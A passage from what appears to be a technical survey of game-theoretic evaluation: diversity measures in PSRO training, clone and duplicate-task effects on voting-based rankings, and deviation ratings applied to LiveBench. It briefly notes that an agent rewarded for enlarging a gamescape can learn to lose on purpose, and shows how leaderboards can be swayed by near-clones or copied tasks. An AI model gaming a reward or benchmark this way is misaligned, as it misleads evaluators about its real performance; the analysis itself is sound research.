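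Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, separate the two ideas. Their behavioural diversity compares how often agents reach each situation and take each action in it. Their response diversity is payoff-based. It measures how far a new agent's row $a$ lies from the nearest mixture of existing rows $a_j$:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \Big\|\sum_j \beta_j a_j - a\Big\|^2,$$

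where the weights $\beta_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A copy or a mixture scores exactly 0. Duplicate opponents still matter, because the sum of squares counts a difference against the same opponent twice if that opponent appears twice.

The word "behavioural" can mislead. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, use it for a measure that they compute entirely from payoffs. They imagine drawing a random subset of the population by a rule that rarely picks agents with similar rows together, and define diversity as the expected size of that subset. If $M$ is the payoff matrix and $I$ the identity matrix, this is

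$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I - (MM^\top + I)^{-1}\big).$$

The expected size has an advantage over counting independent rows because small variations between agents add little to it. For example, if a population already has a player who chooses rock 99% of the time, adding one who chooses it 98% of the time hardly raises the expected size.

Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that the measure remains well defined when the population contains duplicates, but duplicates still increase it. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1.5 with one copy of each strategy, 1.67 with two copies of scissors and 1.91 with ten. It can't exceed 2 here because the matrix stays at rank 2, so the reward for copying is limited. In their experiments, training with this measure nevertheless did at least as well as the PSRO methods they compared it with on payoff tables from 28 real games. It also achieved the lowest exploitability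 on a table of 888 agents trained for StarCraft II.

Rewarding different behaviour alone can be a bad idea. Liu and colleagues added their diversity terms to a version of PSRO that trains several agents in parallel, and tested it on a game in which players choose points on a plane and cyclic advantages matter:

| Diversity term | Exploitability × 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 |
| Response diversity | 13.8 |
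| Behavioural diversity | 41.1 |
| Both | 13.3 |

Behavioural diversity alone tripled the exploitability, and combining both kinds of diversity gave no improvement over using neither. Liu and colleagues respond that exploitability is an unfair score for a population. If a player has rock, paper and scissors but the training opponent has only rock, the player's equilibrium strategy is to choose paper every time. That strategy is easy to exploit, even though the population could also have produced the even mixture, which is unexploitable. They propose scoring a population by the best payoff that any of its mixtures can guarantee against a given set of opponents. By this score, the combined method came first at four of five levels of opponent strength, mostly by small margins. It also had the lowest exploitability in the StarCraft table, after extensive tuning of the diversity weights.

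The same problem appears when language models write the agents. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) measures diversity by converting each program's code into a list of numbers and plotting the programs on a map with 625 cells. A variant that searched only for new programs covered much of the map but did not find high-quality programs. A map of code can also place two programs in different cells even if they play identically.

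### When greater diversity does not lower exploitability

Payoff-based diversity has problems too. Perez Nieves and colleagues repeat a counterexample from earlier work in which rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy that earns 0.4 against each of the others. The rectified method never finds it. Rock trains against rock and scissors, where playing rock again earns an average of 0.5 and the new strategy earns only 0.4. The same reasoning applies to paper and scissors, so the loop stops with three agents that all lose to the fourth strategy. An ordinary response to the equilibrium mix would find that strategy immediately, because nothing else earns more than 0 against the mix. Perez Nieves and colleagues add that the developers of the StarCraft agents had found it more important to overcome weaknesses than to amplify strengths.

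*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu et al., 2023) makes a more general objection by proving that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability, which is the exploitability of a population's least exploitable mixture. The paper scores populations by this measure, which does not change when a population gains a copy or any other agent whose play it could already reproduce by mixing.

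In the paper's example, one player can also use stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors, while the opponent has only the ordinary ones. The player's population so far contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The opponent's pool contains rock, paper and a strategy that picks between those two with equal probability, but not scissors.

| Player's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
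|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Strong paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Candidate: coin toss between rock and strong rock | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Strong scissors looks like a copy of scissors if we see only its results against the pool. The coin toss does no better than strong rock against any opponent, and it looks new only because it loses more, which puts its results outside the gamescape. A developer who selected for a larger gamescape would therefore have kept the coin toss and rejected strong scissors. But in the full game, adding strong scissors raises the payoff that the original population can guarantee from 0.2 to 0.33, while adding the coin toss leaves it unchanged.

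Yao and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for enlarging the gamescape can learn to lose on purpose, because unusual losses enlarge it. They instead reward a new agent for its distance from every mixture of the existing agents' play, so two agents with the same results can still count as different. In their experiments, this reward helped only when weighted moderately. In Leduc, a small poker game, exploitability was 0.590 with no diversity reward, 0.356 with the best weight and 0.664 with the largest weight they tried. They prove that adding an agent outside the existing mixtures will not raise population exploitability, but not that the most distant candidate will lower it most.

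More recent work selects agents directly by their effect on population exploitability. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any rule that chooses the next training target from the current payoff matrix alone, there is a game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every available strategy first. Their method trains several candidates against different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate.

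Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards and about 154 million steps for each method. The new method reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for the ordinary equilibrium response and 0.211 when Yao and colleagues' diversity reward was added to that response. The diversity reward did help when the training target was a uniform mix, lowering exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149. Zhang and colleagues also used diversity to generate candidates for their own method, which helped most in Leduc poker and less consistently elsewhere. Diversity seems more useful for finding candidates than for deciding which ones to keep.

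### Choosing opponents for a test

A good training population can be a poor test population. Suppose a game includes a move that always forces a tie. An agent that always plays this move has an exploitability of zero, so a training population needs no other agent to reach an equilibrium. This agent would be useless as the only test opponent, because every agent would score 0 against it. A test of how well agents exploit mistakes has to include opponents that make mistakes, even though such opponents often have zero weight in the equilibrium.

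Redundant opponents affect some scores but not others. If an opponent is an exact mixture of others, its winnings against any agent are a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest of them. Removing it therefore leaves within-population exploitability unchanged. Redundant opponents do affect scores that are uniform averages. In that case, reducing their weights is safer than deleting them, because a later entrant might get different results against opponents that had seemed equivalent.

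Checking for redundancy also requires more than the existing payoff matrix. Because of noise, a copy measured in fresh matches will usually appear to lie slightly outside the gamescape, so an exact test would miss most copies. And as the strong scissors example shows, a useful agent can look exactly like a copy when the population lacks an opponent that would reveal the difference. One remedy is to train new opponents against each of two suspected duplicates, then test those opponents against the duplicate they didn't train on. Lanctot and colleagues already trained learning agents against each of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs separately. If the agents trained against Marble did equally well against Granite, and vice versa, this would be much better evidence than their similar averages that the two programs are near-clones.

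When there is room for only a fixed number of agents, dropping the one with the lowest average is risky. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that this agent may lose to several weak agents and still be the one that beats the strongest. During training, they instead sort the agents into layers using successive equilibria and remove the weakest agent from the lowest layer. This protects agents that are part of an important cycle, but it can still remove the easy opponents needed to test exploitation. In tests of cooperation, agents with equivalent conventions also cannot stand in for one another, because they may fail when paired.

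## Voting methods and the dispute over duplicate tasks

Nash averaging requires scores on a common scale, and its ratings can depend on only a handful of tasks. Lanctot and colleagues avoid both problems by treating an evaluation as an election in which the agents are candidates and the tasks are voters. Each task provides one ballot, ranking the agents by their scores on that task. An Atari game with scores in the tens of thousands therefore counts as much as one with scores in the tens.

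Voting theorists have studied copied candidates since the 1980s, so some voting methods are proven to protect against copied agents. Copying a task adds a voter rather than a candidate, and researchers disagree about whether the extra vote should count.

### Elections among agents

Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the idea with three athletes and five events:

| Ranking, best to worst | Events with this ranking |
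|---|---|
| C, A, B | two |
| B, C, A | one |
| A, C, B | one |
| A, B, C | one |

Plurality voting counts first places, so A and C tie with two each. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and A and C tie again with six points each. Elo, applied to the same results, also rates A and C equally. But C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three of the five. This makes C the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate on a majority of ballots. A Condorcet method always elects such a candidate if there is one.

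Ranked Pairs is a Condorcet method. It accepts head-to-head results one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The candidate with no losses among the accepted results wins.

Individual games can also serve as voters. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, and used each game's final standings as a ballot. They tested how well each method's overall ranking predicted the standings in held-out games. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents a player beats head to head, predicted best and clearly outperformed Elo. It has no protection against clones, so the method that predicts best is not necessarily the one that handles copies best.

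### What a copied candidate changes

In an election, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, though voters may still prefer one clone to another. Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman defined in 1987, requires that removing a clone does not change whether a member of its group wins or which outside candidates win. Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend, according to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025).

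Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, here 12 tasks, in which A2 is a copy of A1:

| Number of tasks | Ranking without A2 | Ranking with A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1, B, C | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A1, B, C | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A1 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A1, B | C, A2, A1, B |

Without the copy, A1 wins under plurality with five first places to B's four and C's three. Adding the copy splits A1's first places, leaving three for A1 and two for A2, so B wins.

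Ranked Pairs avoids this problem. Without the copy, B beats C by 9 to 3, A1 beats B by 8 to 4, and C beats A1 by 7 to 5. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third, so A1 wins. With the copy, A2 has the same results as A1 against B and C, and beats A1 by 9 to 3. A2 wins, so the winner still comes from the same pair.

The Borda count can reward copying. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks and so leads 3 points to 2. B's developer then enters a slightly worse copy, which ranks directly below B on every task. A now gets two points on each of the three tasks it wins, for a total of 6. B gets one point on each of those tasks and two on each of the others, for a total of 7, and wins. Under Ranked Pairs, A still wins, because it beats both B and the copy by 3 to 2. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) lists plurality and Borda among the methods that fail Tideman's condition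 and notes that the effect of clones on the chance of winning varies between methods.

Something like vote splitting appears in the Atari data. When Lanctot and colleagues added human and random play to the eight learning programs, plurality ranked humans first, with wins in 19 of the 54 games. The programs together won the other 35, but the best of them, Rainbow, won only 11. Head to head, humans lost to six of the eight programs on a majority of games, and the Condorcet methods ranked humans seventh out of ten. Most of the programs were variants of one design, though not clones, and they split the first places because they did well on many of the same games.

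### Maximal lotteries

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. In the 12-task example, A1, B and C form a cycle. Ranked Pairs breaks the cycle at its weakest result, while a maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the candidates. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of tasks that rank $x$ above $y$ minus the number that rank $y$ above $x$. A lottery with probabilities $p_x$ is maximal if

$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every candidate } y.$$

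On average, a candidate drawn from a maximal lottery at least ties with any opponent. This is also the condition for an equilibrium strategy, so a maximal lottery is an equilibrium of the meta-game whose payoffs are the majority margins $M$.

In the example, A1 beats B by 4, B beats C by 6 and C beats A1 by 2. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A1 has 1/2, B has 1/6 and C has 1/3. A2 beats A1 and does as well as A1 against B and C, so when A2 enters, it takes all of A1's probability and the probabilities of B and C stay the same.

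Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries. This method elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It is also population consistent: if it selects the same agent on two separate sets of tasks, it selects that agent on the combined set. No method that always names a definite winner can have both properties. Unlike Nash averaging, a maximal lottery ignores the size of each win, so seven narrow wins count for more than one very large one.

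Like α-Rank, it rates agents by probability mass rather than payoff, so when clones split the original agent's probability, each can rank below agents that the original outranked.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues compute a maximal lottery, remove every agent with positive probability, and repeat with the remaining agents. On AgentBench, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, and GPT-4 won the first.

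They write that this repetition preserves the method's guarantees. However, a constructed example shows that clones can change the full ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks. D loses to A by four tasks and to B and C by two. E beats A by two tasks and loses to B and C by two. D beats E by two. The first round selects A, B and C, and D then ranks above E. If we add a copy of A that ranks directly below A on every task, the first round still selects A, B and C, but the copy remains and forms a cycle with D and E. The copy beats D by four, D beats E by two, and E beats the copy by two. The next lottery gives E a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, so E ranks above D.

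### Which of the clones wins

Independence of clones protects a group's chance of winning but does not determine which member wins. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is independent of clones. In the 12-task example, it eliminates A2, then C, then B, and elects A1, even though A2 ranks above A1 on nine of the 12 tasks. If A1 and A2 were two versions of a company's model on a leaderboard, the version that did worse on most tasks would win.

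Composition consistency is a stronger condition that rules this out. Suppose each group of clones is merged into one candidate, one election picks the winning group, and a second election is held among that group's members. A method is composition consistent if running it once on all the original candidates always gives the same result, however the clones are grouped. Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones, and that several methods that are independent of clones are not composition consistent.

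The Schulze method compares two candidates by their strongest chains of head-to-head wins, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, 15 voters rank four candidates, two of which, b and c, are clones. Eight voters prefer b to c, and seven prefer c to b. Chains through the other two candidates connect b to c and c to b, each with a strength of 3. Both chains are stronger than b's direct win by one vote, so b and c tie. A second election between only b and c would choose b.

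Maximal lotteries are composition consistent, and so is one version of Ranked Pairs. Tideman's original version was not even independent of clones when margins tied, so Thomas Zavist and Tideman later fixed this by letting one designated voter's ballot break the ties. Berker and colleagues prove that the later version is also composition consistent, but it gives one voter more influence than the others. In a benchmark with eight tasks, where equal margins are likely, the choice of tie-breaking task could easily affect the result. Accepting every candidate that wins under some voter's tie-breaking treats the voters equally and preserves independence of clones, but loses composition consistency.

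Berker and colleagues also show how to make almost any voting method composition consistent by arranging the clones in a tree and running the method at each branch. This works for choosing winners. For full rankings, such as leaderboards, they prove that no method can both treat all voters equally and be composition consistent.

### Clones on 99% of the tasks

All these guarantees require that no task ranks another agent between two clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studies near-clones, pairs of candidates that a small share of voters (here, tasks) do separate in this way. With four or more candidates, however small that share is, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method can each give a result that changes whichever of the two near-clones is removed.

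His example for Ranked Pairs works with any sufficiently large number of voters. With 1,300 tasks, A and B are adjacent on all but 13, and A outscores B on 1,290. These are the other margins:

| Result | Margin in tasks |
|---|---|
| B beats C | 12 |
| C beats A | 8 |
| A beats D | 4 |
| D beats B | 2 |
| C ties with D | 0 |

Without B, C wins. With B, the method accepts A's huge win over B and then B's win over C, so it has to skip C's win over A, and A wins. The developer of A could therefore move A from second place to first by also entering a slightly worse variant. If A were removed instead of B, D would win.

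The example works only when contests are very close. A third agent's margins against two near-clones can differ by at most twice the number of tasks that rank it between them, so near-clones can affect only results with margins of about that size or smaller. Delemazure also shows that every Condorcet method meets the weaker requirement when there is a Condorcet winner, as there usually is in large elections.

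He found no exact clones in 1,070 local Scottish elections, although many had several candidates from the same party. Of 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges, 22 had at least one pair of exact clones. Small benchmarks resemble the skating competitions because a few tasks, like a few judges, can easily agree by chance. Across his data, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner. The guarantees for exact clones are therefore a useful guide in practice, but they do not always extend to near-clones.

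### Should a copied task count?

Balduzzi and colleagues want ratings to ignore copied tasks as well as copied agents, so that evaluators can include all the tasks and agents they have without curating them. Lanctot and colleagues disagree about tasks. They argue that if copies make no difference, an evaluator has no way to express that some tasks matter more than others. With a voting method, an evaluator who wants web shopping to count double can include its ballot twice.

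The other objection to Nash averaging is that its equilibrium may use very few tasks. It gave positive weight to only four of 54 Atari games and two of eight AgentBench tasks. It produced a tie for first place in both cases, while all nine voting methods ranked Rainbow first among the eight Atari programs and GPT-4 first on AgentBench.

The second objection concerns equilibria more than the treatment of copies. An evaluator could delete exact duplicates and average over the remaining tasks, which would ignore copies and still use every distinct task, but this would not help with near-clones. Lanctot and colleagues also applied α-Rank to a game between agents and Atari tasks, and it gave every Atari game a weight between 0.5% and 5.7%. But α-Rank is not clone invariant, so it does not offer what Balduzzi and colleagues want either.

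Ignoring repeated ballots would be a drastic step for a voting method. Suppose X beats Y on 99 tasks and loses on one. With two agents, only two ballots are possible, so removing the repeats leaves one vote each and a tie. Yet the 99 tasks may be entirely different and still have the same winner, so it is hard to judge from ballots alone whether two tasks are copies. Accidental agreement becomes rare with more agents, and Lanctot and colleagues found that no two of the 54 Atari games produced the same ranking of the eight programs.

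If every task counts as a ballot, an interested party could change the winner by adding tasks. On AgentBench, GPT-4 comes first on seven tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on one, web shopping. Seven extra copies of web shopping would put GPT-3.5 Turbo first on eight of 15 ballots, a majority, so any Condorcet method would elect it. The copies would not change the result under Nash averaging, but GPT-3.5 Turbo already ties for first under that method with a single web shopping task.

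*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem for public leaderboards, where anyone can submit prompts. It argues that protecting against copied models is not enough, because people can also shift the ranking by submitting many similar prompts. Its method treats prompts as strategies in the evaluation game, so adding redundant prompts does not give them more influence.

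The three positions suit different sources of tasks. Lanctot and colleagues assume an evaluator who has chosen the tasks and may have repeated some on purpose. Balduzzi and colleagues assume a collection that grew without a plan, so repetition carries no information. On a public leaderboard, a thousand similar prompts might come from a thousand people with the same need or from one person with a favourite model. The results look the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs records of who submitted the prompts to tell them apart. If the repetition reflects demand, discarding it loses information about what people use the models for.

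### Eight agents and eight near-clones

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* tests how quickly different methods find the right ranking when data are expensive. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The data are artificial. The eight agents have a known true ranking, and their rankings on the 50 individual tasks vary around it.

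In the clone test, the researchers added eight near-clones, each placed directly above or below an existing agent on every task. They still judged each method only on how it ordered the original eight agents. These figures show the percentage of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds:

| Method | Without near-clones | With eight near-clones |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 0.2 | 0.3 |
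| Elo | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Proportional representation | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Copeland | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Ranked Pairs | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Nash averaging | 8.8 | 11.6 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each agent a rating, choosing the ratings that disagree with as few ballots as possible. The upper confidence bound method mostly tests agents that look strong or have rarely been tested. Proportional representation concentrates on a smaller set of tasks chosen to represent the rest.

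The methods with proven protection against clones did no better than the others. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries made more errors than Elo in both conditions, and their errors grew by a larger factor. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe the final result with complete data and exact clones, because the experiment measures errors while data are still coming in.

Much of the increase probably comes from having less data per agent. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 16 agents form 120, so a method that samples evenly samples each pair about 357 times with eight agents and 83 times with 16. The experiment has no control with eight unrelated extra agents, which would separate this effect from the effect of similarity.

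The uniform average can partly substitute for that control. Here it is an agent's mean score over tasks, so adding other agents cannot change its true value, and only the loss of data can increase its errors. Those errors rose from 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Spreading the data over many more pairs can do more harm to methods that depend on head-to-head results. With near-clones, Ranked Pairs had an error of 2.5%, which fell to 1.0% when it used each agent's average score on each task instead. A version of Nash averaging that updates gradually also had an error of 1.0%, compared with 11.6% for the version that recomputes the equilibrium from all the data so far. In this test, how a method used noisy data evidently mattered more than whether it was independent of clones.

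The uniform average also benefited because the artificial scores all had the same scale. On data from real Atari agents, without near-clones, it put 26% of pairs in the wrong order even after rescaling, while Elo's error was about 1%. The experiment did not duplicate any tasks, so it provides no evidence about the dispute over duplicate tasks.

### A separate equilibrium for each prompt

The dispute arises because evaluators combine many tasks into one ranking. Ma and colleagues developed NashEval to choose agents for each situation. It avoids combining tasks by learning a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt. The voters are the people or judges who compare answers to that prompt.

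The logged comparisons for a given prompt usually don't cover all the models, so NashEval first estimates the missing comparisons from other prompts and corrects for how the logged ones were selected. It then trains a model that takes a prompt and outputs equilibrium weights for the agents, minimising how much an opponent could gain against those weights. The trained model can handle new prompts without solving a new game each time.

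Ma and colleagues show that pooled results can hide large differences between prompts. When they combined all the prompts from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 beat every other model and received all the weight, but on some individual prompts it received none. They also analysed 17,480 human votes from LM Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, comparing 15 models. For English prompts without code, mathematics or detailed instructions, NashEval gave all the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For English programming prompts without mathematics or detailed instructions, it gave all the weight to DeepSeek R1, while a maximal lottery computed directly from the votes gave DeepSeek R1 71.4%.

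These differences between kinds of prompt are plausible but uncertain. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and Ma and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 100 votes, so a lottery for a small group may be based on about one vote per pair. Predicting the winners for a single prompt is also hard. On RouterBench, the test with ten language models, NashEval scored 0.30 for identifying the correct set of winners, where 1 is perfect. The best method that used a single equilibrium for all prompts scored 0.25.

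When each prompt has its own equilibrium, a thousand copies of one prompt do not outweigh the others, because prompts are no longer treated as votes on a common ranking. Copies still affect training indirectly, because the training objective averages over prompts and so gives a repeated prompt more weight. Anyone who wants an overall leaderboard must still decide how much each prompt should count.

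Duplicate voters can also be a problem among the three judges who supplied the RouterBench preferences. If two of them always agreed, they would form a majority on every prompt, and an equilibrium without a smoothing penalty would give all the weight to their favourite model. The third judge's opinion would then have no effect, just as the other tasks would have no effect if an evaluator copied one task until its copies outnumbered them.

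## Deviation ratings for games with several players

When someone compares two language models' answers to the same prompt, the result depends on the choice of each model and the choice of prompt, so the comparison is naturally a three-player game. Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. α-Rank handles any number of players but is not clone invariant. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues present the first rating method that is clone invariant for any number of players and any payoffs.

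### Too many equilibria to choose from

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, and any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. Nash averaging relies on both facts, but neither holds for games in general.

Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each can keep left or right. Each earns 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. If we rate the two strategies by their expected payoffs, left and right get 1 and 0 in the first equilibrium, 0 and 1 in the second, and 0.5 each in the third, so the ratings depend on which equilibrium we choose. Blending equilibria doesn't solve this, because the result may not be an equilibrium. For example, if both drivers keep left three quarters of the time, each would do better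 by always keeping left.

The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of options. A matching game like this one has $2^n - 1$ equilibria if each player has $n$ options, or 1,023 for ten options (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026, *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*). *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* found 128 equilibria in a game with 17 language models and 500 prompts.

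Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended earlier hardness results for three and four players to two-player games that are not zero-sum. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all such games, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Fast algorithms can find approximate equilibria, but their guarantees are weak. The best guarantee so far, from Li and Li (2026) in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, still allows a player to gain up to about 0.31 by changing strategy when payoffs are between 0 and 1. These results describe worst cases, and many games of practical size are easier.

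The choice among equilibria is the main obstacle to clone invariance. One well-known rule starts with players who choose at random and follows the equilibrium as their mistakes become rarer. In the driving game, both drivers choose left and right with equal probability throughout, because the game is symmetric. Listing the first driver's "left" twice adds no new way to drive, but that driver now starts by keeping left two thirds of the time. The second driver then favors left too, and both end up always keeping left. The ratings change from 0.5 each to 1 for left and 0 for right.

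### A signal that both drivers can see

A coarse correlated equilibrium lets players coordinate. For example, a traffic signal might tell both drivers to keep left or both to keep right. Before seeing it, each driver must either agree to follow it or commit to one fixed side. If no driver gains by committing to a side, the signal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions are linear inequalities, so these equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any weighted average of two of them is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

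There are still many equilibria to choose from. In 2022, Marris and colleagues proposed choosing the one with maximum entropy and rating each strategy by its expected payoff. Clones can change these ratings too, as in the driving game. With one copy of each strategy, the drivers toss independent coins in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, and every strategy has a rating of 0.5. Adding a second copy of the first driver's "left" raises the rating of the second driver's "left" to 0.67 and leaves "right" at 0.5.

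Deviation ratings avoid this problem because they don't require a unique equilibrium. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability of the joint choice $a$, and let $G_p(a)$ be player $p$'s payoff. The deviation gain of a strategy $a'_p$ is what player $p$ would gain on average by always playing it while the others follow $\sigma$:

$$\delta_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big],$$

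where $a_{-p}$ stands for the other players' choices. A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no deviation gain is above 0. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Give that value as a rating to the strategies that must attain it, and hold their gains fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

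Each round is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. At least one strategy gets its rating in each round, so there are never more rounds than strategies. Several distributions may produce the final gains, but the gains are unique.

In the driving game, the best signal sends both drivers left half the time and right the other half. A driver earns 1 by following it and 0.5 on average by always keeping to one side, so every strategy has a rating of −0.5.

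Rating the strategies in the prisoner's dilemma takes more than one round. Suppose each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Switching to defection never lowers a player's payoff, so the gain from switching is at least 0, and it is exactly 0 for both players only if both always defect. Defection is therefore rated 0. A player who switched to cooperation against a defector would get −3 instead of −2, so cooperation is rated −1.

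A strategy's highest possible rating is 0. A lower rating shows how much a player would lose by committing to the strategy instead of following the most stable equilibrium, the one that makes losses from deviating as large as possible.

### Why clones and mixtures change nothing

A clone earns the same as the original against any choices by the other players, so its deviation gain is always the same too. The constraint it adds to the linear program therefore repeats the original's. The clone also adds new joint choices, but moving their probability to the matching joint choices with the original changes no one's gain. The same combinations of gains are possible as before, so the algorithm finds the same ratings. In the driving game, every strategy keeps its rating of −0.5 however many copies of "left" there are.

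This argument requires the clone to give every player the same payoffs as the original strategy, not just the player who uses it. Suppose the first driver gets another way to keep left. That driver's payoffs are the same as before, but the second driver earns 2 when both keep left and the first driver uses the new strategy. The second driver's rating for "right" then falls from −0.5 to −1. In a game built from benchmark scores, two models with identical scores on every task meet the requirement.

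Mixtures work in a similar way. If a new strategy's payoffs, for all players, are a weighted average of those of existing strategies, its deviation gain is the same weighted average of their gains. This gain cannot exceed the largest of theirs, so the new strategy adds no new constraint. Its rating is the same weighted average of their ratings, as mixture invariance requires.

### The two-player case again

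In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's deviation gain is its expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mix, minus the player's expected payoff at equilibrium. This equilibrium payoff is the same for all of that player's strategies. Marris and colleagues conclude that deviation ratings differ from Nash averaging ratings only by a constant, which is 0 in a symmetric game.

The two methods can differ when there are several equilibria. In the earlier example where A and B tied and both beat C and D, Nash averaging mixed A and B evenly, so copying B reversed the order of C and D. The deviation algorithm picks the mix that makes the higher of C's and D's ratings as low as possible. That mix is 40% A and 60% B, and it gives both C and D a rating of −2.2. Copying B doesn't change these ratings, so deviation ratings remove that exception to clone invariance.

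Deviation ratings are still sensitive to small changes. In the example of the cycle with an added ranking, each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so the deviation ratings equal the Nash averages and jump at the same point.

### A biased version of Shapley's game

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same option. It is not zero-sum, so it is outside the scope of Nash averaging. Marris and colleagues use a version with unequal winning margins and add a fourth strategy, which plays the game's only Nash equilibrium: rock 36% of the time, paper 41% and scissors 22%. These are the payoffs to the row player:

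| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Nash mix | Uniform average | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −8 | −2 | +4 | −2.82 | −2.21 | −2.82 |
| Paper | +2 | −8 | −1 | −2.82 | −2.46 | −2.82 |
| Scissors | −4 | +1 | −8 | −2.82 | −3.46 | −2.82 |
| Nash mix | −2.95 | −3.82 | −0.76 | −2.82 | −2.59 | −2.82 |

The uniform average ranks rock first, mostly because rock beats scissors by a wide margin, but the deviation ratings are all equal. The most stable signal never gives both players the same option. It pairs rock with paper 55% of the time, paper with scissors 28% and rock with scissors 17%. Which player gets which option is random. Players who follow the signal earn 0 on average, while a player who commits to any of the four strategies gets −2.82.

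The strategy with the highest uniform average depends on the population. Adding one more copy of rock to the table puts paper first, and adding two more copies of paper instead puts scissors first. Marris and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled populations of mixed strategies. Rock had the highest average when they sampled evenly, and scissors did when most of the population played close to paper. The deviation ratings stayed tied in both cases.

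The tie depends on the population containing the whole cycle. If only rock and paper are left, the deviation ratings are −3 for paper and −5 for rock. Marris and colleagues also found that the tie broke when they left out strategies that mostly play scissors, or when no strategy in the population came close to playing a single option. Deviation ratings depend on which distinct strategies the population contains, but not on how often each appears.

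Mixture invariance also has a drawback here. A mixture's rating is always an average of its parts' ratings, so deviation ratings can never place the Nash mix above all of its parts. Yet, as Marris and colleagues point out, the Nash mix is the only unexploitable strategy of the four and arguably deserves first place. An evaluator who wants to reward unpredictability needs another measure, such as exploitability.

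### Four language models tied on LiveBench

The main demonstration uses LiveBench, a benchmark for language models by White, Dooley and colleagues (2024). It had 18 tasks in six categories, such as generating code, solving word puzzles and summarising news articles, and scored answers automatically against known solutions. The developers regularly replace questions so that models cannot have learned the answers in training.

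Marris and colleagues took the results from August 2024 and built a game with two model players and a task player. If $T(m,t)$ is model $m$'s score on task $t$, the payoffs are

$$G_A = T(m_A,t) - T(m_B,t), \qquad G_B = -G_A, \qquad G_T = |G_A|.$$

The model players compete with each other, and the task player earns more for a task that separates their models. The uniform average and Elo produced almost the same ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place under the deviation ratings. A breakdown by task showed that Claude did well at generating code, Gemini at summarising and GPT-4o at Connections, a puzzle about sorting words into groups, while Llama's advantage came from tasks outside the four most influential ones.

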